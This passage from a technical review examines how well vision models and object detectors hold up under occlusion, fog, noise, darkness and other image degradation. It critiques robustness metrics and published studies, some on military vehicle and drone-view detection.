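A wall hiding a quarter of the vehicle does little harm to recognition, because the other 30 patches are intact and attention shifts to them. When every patch is partly spoiled, there are no clean patches for attention to shift to. The network can't ignore only the bad pixels in a patch, because it converts all 256 pixels into one list of numbers before applying attention.

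A little scattered damage can reach almost every patch. If snow or sensor faults hit 1 per cent of pixels at random, only about 8 per cent of patches have no damaged pixels. At 5 per cent, only about two patches in a million have none. This fits the earlier tests in which scattered damage hurt recognition more than large blocks did. Ordinary sensor noise touches every pixel, but it usually does less damage per pixel, and some of it can average out in the numbers computed for a patch.

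*What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) compared standard CLIP with a version fine-tuned for robustness, perhaps more to deliberately crafted distortions than to bad weather. The robust version filtered out high frequencies at its first layer. Standard CLIP's attention followed the edges and textures of objects. The robust version's attention hardly varied with the input, which makes it harder for a poor image to misdirect. Its average similarity across inputs was 0.95, against 0.37 for standard CLIP.

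### Where the features change

In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) traced degraded images through whole detectors from six open-vocabulary families. These detectors draw boxes around whatever objects a user names. The researchers added pixelation, motion blur or simulated air turbulence to test images that were mostly everyday civilian photographs.

Each detector has a backbone, an image network whose features the rest of the detector uses to match words and draw boxes. The researchers took features from four depths of the backbone and plotted them on two-dimensional maps that place similar features close together. At the two shallower depths, clean and heavily pixelated images formed separate clusters, a separation the researchers call feature collapse. The clusters overlapped more at the deeper layers. Detectors with similar backbones showed similar patterns and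 kept similar shares of their accuracy on clean images, even when their other parts and training data differed. Mentioning the low resolution in the text prompt made little difference.

The maps show where the features change, but recognition may fail at a different layer. Pixelation alters the pixels, so early layers are bound to respond differently. Overlap at a deeper layer could mean that the network has discarded a harmless difference in image quality, or that it can no longer tell a lorry from a bush. Reducing the features to two dimensions can also distort the distances between them.

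Pathak and colleagues tested their account by freezing one detector and training only small additions to its backbone on driving scenes. The additions had about 1 per cent as many parameters as the whole detector. Its score rose by 18.9 points in fog, but by 23.4 in partly cloudy weather. On a separate collection of driving scenes in bad weather, which it had not trained on, the gain was only 2.3 points. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from familiarity with roads and traffic. The researchers acknowledge the same difficulty with fine-tuned detectors in general, since a model that finds a cat in snow may simply have trained on similar pictures.

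A detector's features also contain information about how an image was degraded. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) attached a small extra network to a detector's features and trained it to group images by their type of degradation. The network separated noise, blur and other faults into clusters, although the test corruptions were not identical to those in its training. An ordinary detector does not output this information, so it can report no objects without indicating that the image was too poor to trust.

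### Wrong cues or missing information

Some of these losses come from too little detail in the image, regardless of which cues the network uses. In the tests by Pathak and colleagues, objects of up to 32 by 32 pixels lost a larger share of their clean score than objects of at least 96 by 96. The images were pixelated by shrinking them to an eighth of their width and height and then enlarging them again, which left a 32-pixel object with only 4 by 4 distinct samples and a 96-pixel object with 12 by 12. By the Johnson criteria, four samples allow two cycles, half of what people need to recognise a class. The dusk vehicle, at 5 samples by less than 2, would be even harder to recognise.

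Crowding also affected the detectors, which handled images of a single object well but did worse when an image contained more than three. They therefore appeared nearly twice as robust on a collection of mostly large, isolated objects as on everyday photographs. Crowded images tend to contain smaller objects, so lost information may explain part of this effect too.

Comparisons with people also help separate missing information from poor use of it here. In Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test, the older ResNet-50 lost 72 per cent of its accuracy and people lost 24 per cent. At least two-thirds of the network's loss therefore came from its poor use of the information that remained. CLIP lost about as much as people did, so missing information could account for nearly all of its loss, unless people and CLIP share a weakness. A better model's remaining errors are weaker evidence that it relies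 on bad cues.

A more direct check is to change the training while keeping the design and the test images fixed, which is why the repainted photographs were so informative. An engineer can check for the effect of darkness in a similar way, by replacing only the network's stored averages and spreads. If the network then detects the vehicles it had missed, the images still showed them and the network could still recognise them with the weights it had learned.

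Pathak and colleagues tested two versions of a detector called GLEE that had different backbones but went through the same first stage of detection training. On the same pixelated photographs, the version with a small convolutional backbone kept 54 per cent of its score on clean images, and the version with a large transformer kept 88 per cent. The backbones had learned from different images before that stage, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of design. But missing information can't explain the smaller version's extra loss, because both versions were tested on the same photographs. An army that retrained the smaller version on hazy images without changing its backbone might not fix the whole problem.

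## How robustness is measured and what the tests show

The two versions of GLEE kept 54 and 88 per cent of their clean scores on pixelated photographs, but these percentages don't show which version found more objects. Many robustness scores are also relative to a model's clean score, so a model that was poor to begin with can score higher than a better one.

### Drops, averages and expected accuracy

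Testers usually start from a curve. They degrade the same test images in steps, from severity 0 (clean) upwards, and record the model's accuracy *A*(*s*) at each severity *s*. The relative drop at one severity is:

relative drop = [*A*(0) − *A*(*s*)] / *A*(0)

Suppose one model correctly identifies 90 per cent of vehicles in clear air and 45 per cent in haze, while another identifies 60 and 39 per cent. The first loses 50 per cent of its clear-air accuracy and the second loses 35 per cent. The second therefore counts as more robust, although the first is more accurate in both conditions.

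The normalised area under the accuracy curve (NAUC) summarises all the severities in one number. With accuracies *A*₀ to *A*ₙ at evenly spaced severities, it is:

NAUC = (1 / *A*₀) × (1 / *n*) × Σ (*A*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ₊₁) / 2

The sum runs over the *n* steps between neighbouring severities. A model whose accuracy never falls has an NAUC of 100 per cent. Software that labelled every picture "T-72" would also have an NAUC of 100 per cent, because image quality would not affect its accuracy. Multiplying the NAUC by the clean accuracy gives the mean accuracy over all severities, which is usually more useful to someone choosing a model.

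Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing a model with others that are equally good on clean images. Their effective robustness is:

*ρ* = accuracy on the harder images − *β*(accuracy on the standard images)

Here *β* is the expected accuracy on the harder images for an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line through the results of 78 ordinary models. A positive *ρ* means that the model's accuracy on the harder images is higher than *β*. A treatment can raise *ρ* while lowering both accuracies, so the researchers also report the change in accuracy on the harder images. A useful treatment has to improve both *ρ* and accuracy on the harder images.

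### ImageNet-C and its successors

Most graded tests follow the pattern of ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. Three of the corruptions are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four alter the contrast, warp the image, pixelate it or compress it.

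Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's total errors under each corruption by those of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, so that hard corruptions would not dominate the average. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, meaning it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted images, compared with 45 per cent fewer on clean ones. When they subtracted each network's clean errors first, the ResNets looked no more robust than AlexNet, and perhaps slightly less so. The later networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they did better on all images.

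The average ImageNet-C score gives frost the same weight as fog, so it doesn't reflect the weather in any particular place. An army could recalculate the average with weights for the conditions it expects. It would also need tests for occlusion, which *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out is missing from ImageNet-C.

Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to disclose it if they did. A network trained on them would be tested on kinds of image degradation it had already seen, whereas battlefield images are often degraded in ways a network has not seen before.

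Graded corruptions have nothing to do with the model under test. An attacker can instead search for the small change that does the most harm to one particular model, and resistance to such changes is called adversarial robustness. The two properties have different definitions:

- Corruption robustness is the average, over a set of corruptions *c*, of the probability that *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*.
- Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *y*, over all changes *δ* below a set size.

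Here *f*(*x*) is the model's answer to image *x*, and *y* is the correct label. A simple model might add up the brightness of the dusk vehicle's 560 pixels. If noise raises or lowers each pixel by one grey level at random, most of the changes cancel, and the total typically shifts by √560, or about 24. An attacker who raises every pixel by one level shifts the total by 560. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still fail against a crafted change that is just as faint.

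Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against crafted inputs also made a network's answers steadier under ordinary disturbances. Taori and colleagues found that networks trained against crafted changes were unusually consistent across neighbouring video frames. On one of the two video collections, these networks averaged 6.7 points higher accuracy on the worst frame than their accuracy on the main frame predicted. But versions of ResNet-50 trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the standard network, so the extra consistency did not make up for their lower overall accuracy.

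### Military vehicles behind grey masks

The fullest published test on military vehicles is the occlusion study by van Woerden and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO. They tested nine pretrained CLIP-type models on 18 classes, including five tanks, several armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled guns, and a military truck. They collected about 50 public photographs per class and set aside 20 from each class for training and validation, which left roughly 540 for the test.

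Grey masks covered from 0 to 100 per cent of each picture, in steps of 5. The patterns were the ones described earlier: snow dots, rain streaks, a sliding block, six vertical bars and random squares of a grid. The last column of the table multiplies clean accuracy by average NAUC:

| Model | Clean accuracy | NAUC, snow | NAUC, average of five patterns | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50x4 | 34.8% | 38.2% | 48.4% | 16.8% |
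| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 31.0% | 50.2% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 61.7% | 21.5% |
| CLIPA L | 55.6% | 54.0% | 65.1% | 36.2% |
| CLIPA H | 65.2% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 45.1% |
| CLIPA G | 68.5% | 64.6% | 72.0% | 49.3% |
| PE-Core B | 70.5% | 47.4% | 56.0% | 39.5% |
| PE-Core L | 81.0% | 60.4% | 71.8% | 58.2% |
| PE-Core G | 88.5% | 71.4% | 76.6% | 67.8% |

The first three models in the table are OpenAI's originals. CLIPA and PE-Core are later families with improved training. Within each family, the models are listed from smallest to largest.

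Scattered patterns such as snow and rain reduced accuracy the most. For PE-Core L, the NAUC was about 61 per cent for snow and rain and about 79 per cent for the other three patterns. With roughly 80 per cent of the picture covered, the model's accuracy fell by 21.6 points to about 59 per cent with bars, and by 60.2 points to about 21 per cent with rain. According to the paper, dispersed patterns were worse in every experiment, but its own figures contain one exception. ViT-B/16 scored slightly lower with bars (54.5 per cent) than with rain (54.7), and clearly lower than with snow.

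The convolutional network ResNet-50x4 and the transformer ViT-B/16 allow an unusually fair comparison. They are similar in size and have the same accuracy on clean images, so dividing by *A*₀ favours neither. The transformer's NAUC was 22 points higher in both snow and rain, but only 2.6 points higher for the sliding block. This fits the earlier account of attention, which can shift to intact patches. Neither model would be much use in the field, because both misidentified nearly two-thirds of the vehicles even when nothing obscured them.

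Larger models did better within each family. Average NAUC rose by 6.9 points from CLIPA L to CLIPA G and by 20.6 points from PE-Core B to PE-Core G. Some of the PE-Core gain may come from higher image resolution, since the smallest PE-Core model takes images 224 pixels wide and the largest takes images 448 pixels wide.

The same problem affects the comparison of training methods. Van Woerden and colleagues credit PE-Core L's lead over CLIPA L to better training data and augmentation. They write that the two models share an input size, but the model names in their tables give 336 pixels for PE-Core L and 224 for CLIPA L. CLIPA H is a fairer comparison because it also takes 336 pixels, though it is about twice as large as PE-Core L. PE-Core L leads CLIPA H by only 2.6 points in average NAUC, compared with 6.7 over CLIPA L, but is still 16 points more accurate than CLIPA H on clean images.

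### What the NAUC hides

PE-Core B ranks as less robust than CLIPA L because its average NAUC is lower, at 56.0 per cent against 65.1. But over all patterns and severities, it correctly identified more vehicles, 39.5 per cent against 36.2. PE-Core B lost a larger share of its accuracy because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

Part of this effect is arithmetical. When a mask covers the whole picture, every model can only guess among 18 classes and will be right about 5.6 per cent of the time. That is 16 per cent of ViT-B/16's clean accuracy but only 6 per cent of PE-Core G's, so measuring accuracy as a share of clean accuracy favours the weaker model.

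A buyer who compared models only on clean accuracy would also be misled. PE-Core B beats CLIPA G by two points on clean images but trails it by an average of almost ten on masked ones. Results from the CLIPA models suggest that a model with PE-Core B's clean accuracy, 70.5 per cent, should average around 50 per cent on masked images. PE-Core B falls about ten points short of that, which is the kind of gap effective robustness is designed to measure.

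The choice of measure matters most for fine-tuning. The researchers trained CLIPA L further on 16 photographs per class in two ways. A linear probe trains only a final layer that assigns the classes, while full fine-tuning adjusts the whole network.

| Version of CLIPA L | Clean accuracy | NAUC, snow | Mean accuracy, snow | Mean accuracy, all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% | 36.2% |
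| Linear probe | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% | 48.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% | 58.7% |

By NAUC, the linear probe made the model much less robust to snow. By mean accuracy, it made no difference. (The paper's abstract gives the probe's clean accuracy as 88.0 per cent, which would raise its mean to 31.7.)

Which model did better also depended on the amount of snow. With no snow, the probe was 28 points ahead of the original model, but with 30 per cent of the picture covered it was six points behind, at 43.1 per cent against 49.1. An army should therefore prefer the probe if it expects light snow and the original if it expects heavy snow. The whole curve is worth publishing because neither the mean nor any other single number can show this change.

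Full fine-tuning avoids this compromise. Van Woerden and colleagues found that the fully fine-tuned model matched or beat the original at every level of snow and averaged 11.5 points better. They still call fine-tuning a trade-off in their abstract because the fully fine-tuned model's snow NAUC is 9.5 points lower, though they later acknowledge that dividing by a higher clean accuracy explains part of the decline. A buyer who chose between the two models by NAUC would pick the original, even though it performed worse in snow on average.

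The study's researchers ran each evaluation once, on a private set of images that nobody else can check. With about 540 test photographs, an accuracy of 55.6 per cent has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so small differences in the tables may be due to chance. The models only had to name the vehicle in a photograph, while a drone's software also has to find it.

The masks replaced pixels with one flat grey, and no picture contained real smoke, leaves or falling snow. Real smoke lowers contrast without removing it, and a snowflake close to the lens blurs into a pale translucent disc. The masks also hid far more of the picture than most weather does. Half of the levels in each average cover more than half of the picture, and at the highest levels the image holds little or no information that any model could use.

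### People seen from the air

AegisBench, the civilian test of search-and-rescue detectors, comes closer to a drone's view. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors of different designs (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR) on clean aerial photographs of people and measured their recall under nine corruptions at three severities. They set each detector's confidence threshold on clean images and kept it fixed, as a crew in the field would have to. AegisBench is a preprint by two high-school authors, but they have published their code and the result for every condition.

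They used two sets of photographs. SARD shows staged rescues from low altitude, and HERIDAL shows wilderness from higher up. The table gives the range of recall across the three detectors at the strongest severity:

| Condition | SARD | HERIDAL |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.879–0.891 | 0.745–0.792 |
| Sun glare on water | 0.629–0.666 | 0.614–0.682 |
| Rain | 0.778–0.855 | 0.003–0.056 |
| Motion blur | 0.329–0.478 | 0.000–0.003 |
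| Smoke | 0.303–0.391 | 0.148–0.407 |
| Dust | 0.050–0.160 | 0.071–0.104 |
| Low light | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Simulated rain did little harm to detection on SARD, but it made the detectors miss almost everyone on HERIDAL. As with motion blur, the software scaled the rain to the size of the frame, regardless of how large the people in it were. The strongest streaks were about 19 pixels long on SARD's frames and 120 on HERIDAL's, while most people in both sets measured between 32 and 96 pixels. A claim that a detector is "robust to rain" therefore means little without the target size and streak length.

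Severity levels aren't comparable between corruptions. The strongest smoke and the strongest dust reduced overall contrast to almost the same value, yet YOLOv11's recall on SARD was 0.391 in smoke and 0.058 in dust. The dust was brown, patchier and slightly grainy, and the researchers did not test which of these differences mattered.

Errors can also go unnoticed when only recall is measured. Glare reduced Faster R-CNN's recall on SARD by about 28 per cent, a moderate loss, but its false alarms rose from 33 to 655. Its precision fell from 0.967 to 0.513, which means nearly half of its boxes marked something other than a person.

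In the darkest setting, no detector found anyone in either dataset. The fixed threshold didn't cause this, because mAP, which covers all thresholds, was 0.010 or lower. Some of these failures may well be unavoidable. Missing information can't explain all the missed detections in milder darkness, because when the HERIDAL pictures were darkened by only 1.6 stops, RT-DETR found nobody, while Faster R-CNN still found 45 per cent of the people in the same pictures.

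Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked the simulated result against 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. YOLOv11 found 2 of the 759 people in them. This is not strong confirmation, because the photographs show lit city streets instead of open country, and there was no daytime test on the same scenes, where the detector might also have missed most of the people.

The researchers also fine-tuned YOLOv11 on milder simulated darkness, which raised its recall at the darkest simulated level from zero to 0.188. But on the real night photographs, it found only 4 people instead of 2. Either the simulation differs from real night in some important way, or most of the real misses had little to do with darkness.

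### Real weather on the road

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, avoided simulation altogether. They trained five detectors on about 12,400 photographs of clear daytime driving from one civilian collection, BDD100K. They then tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from another, ACDC. The table gives the range of relative drops in mAP, which they averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people:

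| Condition | Relative drop in mAP |
|---|---|
| Fog | 0–3% |
| Snow | 16–24% |
| Rain | 19–35% |
| Night | 50–63% |

Night was the worst condition for every detector, as in AegisBench, but the size of the drop is less certain. The night images contain 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and the average score gives each class equal weight. For YOLO11m, the strongest detector, the score fell by 22 per cent for cars and 91 per cent for trucks. Buses and trucks together account for about 73 per cent of its overall decline.

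The fog result seems surprising given that the strongest smoke and dust in AegisBench removed 47 to 94 per cent of the detectors' recall. Distance may explain some of the difference. By the haze formula, when visibility in fog is about 400 metres, a car 50 metres ahead keeps about 61 per cent of its contrast, while a vehicle two kilometres away keeps almost none. A detector that works in fog on the road could therefore still be useless on a distant drone in the same fog.

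The two collections also differ in ways other than weather. YOLO11m scored slightly higher in fog (0.688) than on its own clear test images (0.682). Fog is unlikely to make cars easier to find, so the foggy scenes were probably easier for some other reason. The rain and night scenes may also have been easier or harder for reasons unrelated to the weather, and the test included no clear-weather ACDC images to check this against.

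Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by dividing each one's average score in bad weather by its score in clear weather. This ratio has the same weakness as the NAUC. Faster R-CNN ranks first with 0.80, ahead of YOLO11m with 0.75, but YOLO11m performed better in bad weather, with an average mAP of 0.51 compared with 0.45 for Faster R-CNN.

### Camouflage and the meaning of "dark"

Camouflaged targets are a particular concern for armies. The closest civilian test, *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026), uses 2,026 photographs of hidden objects, mostly animals, with eight types of corruption at five levels of severity. Networks had to mark the exact outline of each object. The Dice score measures the result as twice the overlap between the marked and true areas, divided by the sum of those areas.

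SINet-v2, the strongest network on clean images, scored 0.734 on them. Averaged over the five severities, its score fell to 0.549 with motion blur, 0.566 with noise and 0.580 with ordinary blur. Fog and darkening barely lowered it, to 0.730 and 0.731. An animal the same colour as its background differs from it mainly in fine texture and faint edges, which blur and noise destroy.

Sayem and AegisBench simulate darkness differently, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Sayem multiplied the pixel values by a factor as low as 0.30 and added no noise. With the usual encoding of photographs, a factor of 0.30 removes about 3.8 stops of light. AegisBench's middle setting removes only 2.9 stops but also adds the noise that comes with low light, and on SARD it reduced recall to between 0.007 and 0.077.

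Noise is the most likely cause of the difference in results, since dimming a finished picture removes little information. But the networks and tasks also differed, and Vinaykumar and Kamasani list the separate effects of brightness and noise as an open question. The fog tests differed in severity too, with Sayem's heaviest fog leaving 56 per cent of the contrast and AegisBench's heaviest smoke leaving about 25 per cent.

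Sayem's own network, RobustCODLite, kept 92.3 per cent of its clean score on average, against 87.7 per cent for SINet-v2. But SINet-v2 had the higher mean score on corrupted images, 0.644 against 0.632. RobustCODLite had also trained on the same eight corruptions, at all but the highest severity, while the other networks had not. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged this practice, and RobustCODLite's advantage may not extend to new kinds of corruption.

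### A drone study that tests familiar damage

The same question matters even more for a study of military targets by Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*. They used KIIT-MiTA, a collection of 1,700 drone photographs with labels for soldiers, tanks, artillery, radars and three other classes, and made four altered copies of it. They trained a small YOLOv11 detector on each copy:

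| Copy | How they made it | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | Removed the colour | 0.603 |
| "Thermal" | Recoloured the grey picture to look like a heat image | 0.680 |
| "Night vision" | Brightened the grey picture and tinted it green | 0.701 |
| "ObscuraVision" | Added slight blur and fog, and small changes in contrast | 0.694 |

The experiment by Shuvo and colleagues can't support their conclusion that the detector is reliable in visually degraded scenes, because each detector was trained and tested on images with the same alteration. None was tested on unfamiliar damage. In the terms used earlier for splitting a drop in accuracy, the scores correspond to *B*, the accuracy after suitable training. *A* is missing because they did not report results for a detector trained and tested on the original photographs, and *C* is missing because they did not test a detector trained on the originals on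 the altered images.

The labels are also misleading. The "thermal" copy shows a white lorry as hot and a black one as cold, whereas a real thermal image would show the heat of a running engine. The "night vision" pictures are brighter than the originals and contain no added noise. The blur and fog in the fourth copy are deliberately mild.

In the table, the "thermal" and "night vision" copies score 0.08 to 0.10 higher than the grey picture. They are made from the grey picture alone, so by the data-processing inequality they can't hold more information about the targets than it does. The gain must come from something else, such as the changed contrast or luck in a single training run, and it is as large as many of the effects that robustness studies report.

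### Whether simulated damage predicts real damage

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. It compared their rankings on simulated and real footage, which is a direct way to check a simulation. The simulated set contains driving and everyday scenes with twelve types of corruption. The real set contains 572 driving videos, most of them filmed at night or in rain, snow or fog. Answering whether a car stopped at a red light is a different task from drawing a box around a tank, so the results are only indirectly relevant to detectors.

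Every model lost 7.8 to 11.4 points of accuracy on videos with simulated damage, compared with clean versions of the same videos. Some rankings reversed on real footage. Gemma 4 (31B) beat Cosmos-Reason2 (32B) by 3.4 to 7.0 points in simulated rain, snow, fog and night, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in all four real conditions. The scenes and questions differed between the two sets, so the reversal can't be attributed to the simulation alone.

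Such reversals are not typical. When the 23 models are ranked by overall score on each set, the rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order. A buyer who chose from the top of the simulated ranking would usually have got one of the better models for real weather.

That agreement might only show that good models do well on everything, including clean videos. Taori and colleagues designed a measure called effective robustness to remove this effect. They tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. These included simulated noise, blur and weather, as well as several sets of unmodified photographs and video frames that differ from ImageNet's. An earlier experiment had found that people do about as well on at least one of those sets as on the original test, so harder images probably don't explain the models' lower scores.

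The study found that, among models with similar standard accuracy, those that were more robust to simulated damage did little or no better on unmodified images. Most techniques designed to improve robustness made no difference on those images. Training on much larger and more varied collections sometimes helped a little. The best models trained this way scored one or two percentage points higher than expected on new collections of photographs, but one network trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than expected.

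This is limited evidence that robustness to simulated fog doesn't carry over to real fog, because the unmodified images differ from ImageNet in their scenes, objects and viewpoints, not in haze or darkness. Robustness to simulated fog could still help with real fog even if it doesn't help with unfamiliar scenes. The 204 models also predate CLIP and the other models in the TNO study.

GRAPE-Bench provides newer and more favourable evidence. When He and colleagues trained one model, Qwen3.5-9B, on simulated damage alone, its accuracy on the real videos rose from 76.7 to 81.1 per cent, with gains in all four conditions. Some of that may reflect practice with the question format. A higher score on simulated videos also did not always mean better accuracy on real ones. At a high learning rate, increasing training from half a pass through the simulated data to two passes raised accuracy on simulated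 videos from 85.7 to 87.4 per cent but lowered it on real ones from 77.8 to 75.0 per cent.

An army could test a haze simulation directly by filming the same vehicles from the same place in clear air and in real haze. It could then add simulated haze to the clear footage and compare the detector's misses in the two hazy versions. None of these studies had such matched footage, which is especially hard to get for a battlefield.

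## Training models on degraded images

According to the training explanation, suitable training would prevent these failures. Researchers can test this by training one copy of a network on clean images and another on a mixture of clean and degraded ones, then comparing both on the same degraded test images. Training on the mixture usually helps a great deal with the kinds of degradation it included, but much less when the degradation is severe, and sometimes not at all with other kinds.

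### How the training works

The usual method changes the training images and leaves the network's design alone:

1. Choose the degradations expected in use, such as haze and sensor noise.
2. Set a range of severities for each one.
3. In every batch of training images, degrade some at random severities and leave the rest clean.
4. Compute the loss with the original labels, adjust the weights, and repeat with new batches.
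5. Test the network on clean images, and separately on each degradation at each severity.

In *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, Dodge and Karam (2017) used a typical version of this method on civilian photographs. They took VGG16, an early convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it in batches of 32 images. They added noise or blur to half of each batch and left the other half clean so that the network would still work on clear pictures. The noise had a standard deviation between 0 and 100 grey levels, and the software drew a new strength each time it used an image.

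The software degrades each image after people have labelled it, so a box drawn around a vehicle photographed at noon is still in the right place when the frame is darkened to look like dusk. But if the degradation is so heavy that the vehicle disappears, the network is still trained to report a vehicle there. It can then lower its loss only by guessing from the surroundings or from how often vehicles appear, which may cause false alarms on empty hillsides. The range of severities should therefore stop at about the point where the image no longer contains enough information to identify the vehicle.

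### Where the degraded images come from

Generic augmentation adds standard noise, blur or blocked patches that don't imitate any particular camera. It takes a few lines of code, but it can misrepresent the physics, often by adding equally strong noise to every pixel. Real shot noise increases with the light a pixel collects. With the read noise of 5 electrons assumed earlier, a shadowed pixel that collects 25 electrons has total noise of about 7 electrons, and a bright pixel that collects 400 has about 21.

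An engineer who knows the camera can simulate it more closely. To turn a noon frame into a dusk frame, the engineer converts the grey levels back into electrons, reduces the signal (from 10,000 electrons to 100, for example), and draws a random photon count for each pixel. The engineer then adds read noise, rounds the result to whole grey levels, and applies the camera's own smoothing and compression. The noon frame's original noise hardly matters, because the reduction shrinks it from about 100 electrons to 1, while the new noise is about 11 electrons. The engineer has to add any haze or lens blur before the sensor noise.

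Manser, Ramesh and Bahhur presented *Effects of image degradation on algorithm training and performance* (2021) at a conference on automatic target recognition. They described blur using modulation transfer functions, curves that give the share of contrast a camera keeps at each level of detail and that engineers can measure for a real lens. Their preliminary experiments confirmed that training on blurred and noisy images raised accuracy on degraded test images. They recommended repeating the work with more kinds of object, other wavelengths and randomised degradations.

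Real images from bad conditions show effects that a simulation may leave out, such as uneven haze or water on the lens, but they are harder to collect and label. On a test range, an army can record each vehicle's position by satellite navigation and use it to draw the labeling boxes in the images, but it can't do this with enemy vehicles.

### How much of the loss training recovers

*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested the fourth step almost directly, in a civilian study of cameras that watch the sky for small drones. The researchers trained one copy of the detector YOLOv5m on clear colour video and another, with the same settings, on an equal mixture of clear and foggy frames. They repeated each training run three times and tested the detectors on 91 separate videos.

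The researchers generated the fog with the haze formula given earlier, using ten values of *b* from 0.05 to 0.14. They didn't know the real distances in each scene, so they used a rule that makes the fog thickest in the middle of the frame. The table gives the strict form of mAP, which averages over required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. The contrast figures follow from the researchers' formula for a frame 1,920 pixels wide. The last column gives the share of the clear-trained detector's drop that fog training recovered, or (*B* − *C*) / (*A* − *C*) in the terms used earlier.

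| *b* | Contrast left in mid-frame | Clear-trained | Fog-trained | Share of the drop recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 100% | 0.567 | 0.515 | – |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0.373 | 0.496 | 63% |
| 0.07 | 4.7% | 0.188 | 0.463 | 73% |
| 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.088 | 0.408 | 67% |
| 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.038 | 0.243 | 39% |
| 0.14 | 0.2% | 0.022 | 0.093 | 13% |

In the thinner fogs, training recovered about two-thirds of the loss, so the ordinary detector failed there mainly because its training was unsuitable. The haze in the dusk example left 13.5 per cent of the contrast, and even the thinnest fog left slightly less.

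In the thickest fog, training recovered little, and probably couldn't have recovered much more. If a drone was 100 grey levels darker than the sky, the fog would reduce that difference to only 0.2 of a level in the middle of the frame, and rounding would usually erase it. Most of the drones were near the middle because an operator had turned the camera to follow them.

Fog training also made the detector's confidence scores more useful. At *b* = 0.09 and above, the clear-trained detector made no confident correct detections. The fog-trained detector still gave many of its correct detections a score of around 0.8, so an operator could have seen them without lowering the threshold.

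The simulation probably overstates how much the training would help in real fog. The formula weakens the noise in the original frame as much as it weakens the drone, so a network can learn to undo the fog by stretching the contrast, until the fog is dense enough for rounding to prevent it. Real fog adds light with its own shot noise, and the camera's read noise doesn't shrink. The test also used the same ten fog densities as the training. Levy Birkental and colleagues did test fog that was brighter or darker than the training fog. Both detectors did worse as the fog became brighter, but the fog-trained one did better than the other in every case.

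They also cite WARLearn, an earlier method that trains a detector on simulated fog. It scored an mAP of 52.6 per cent on real foggy photographs, 2.1 points above the next-best method. This suggests that training on simulated fog can help a detector in real fog, though the lead over other methods doesn't show how much the fog training contributed.

### The cost in clear weather

On images without fog, the fog-trained detector's mAP was about 9 per cent lower than the clear-trained detector's. When a box needed an overlap of only 0.5 to count as correct, mAP fell only from 0.956 to 0.938, so much of the larger drop came from slightly looser boxes. Recall fell from 91.9 to 89.6 per cent. Precision fell from 97.1 to 94.6 per cent, so the share of false boxes nearly doubled, from 2.9 to 5.4 per cent. False boxes might matter more than loose ones to the crew of an anti-drone gun.

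Whether the cost is worth paying depends on the weather. Suppose that a share *f* of all frames has fog with *b* = 0.09 and the rest are clear. Fog training gains 0.320 in the foggy frames and loses 0.052 in the clear ones, so it raises the average score when:

0.320 *f* > 0.052 (1 − *f*)

This is true when more than 14 per cent of the frames are foggy. The threshold rises to 30 per cent in the thinnest fog, where the gain is only 0.123. An army could also avoid the trade-off by keeping both detectors and switching between them, provided it can reliably tell when there is fog.

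### From one kind of damage to another

Dodge and Karam tested a similar arrangement for noise and blur, along with the simpler alternatives. The table gives mean accuracy over all the strengths they tested, on 50 classes from ImageNet:

| Fine-tuned on | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 52% | 28% |
| Clean and noisy images | 77% | 30% |
| Clean and blurred images | 49% | 67% |
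| Clean, noisy and blurred images | 77% | 63% |
| Three separate networks, combined | 78% | 68% |

Training on noise raised accuracy with noise by 25 points but barely helped with blur. Training on blur slightly lowered accuracy with noise. A single network that trained on both came close to each specialist on its own ground. (In their introduction, Dodge and Karam write that such a network does no better than one trained on a single distortion, but their own figures contradict this.)

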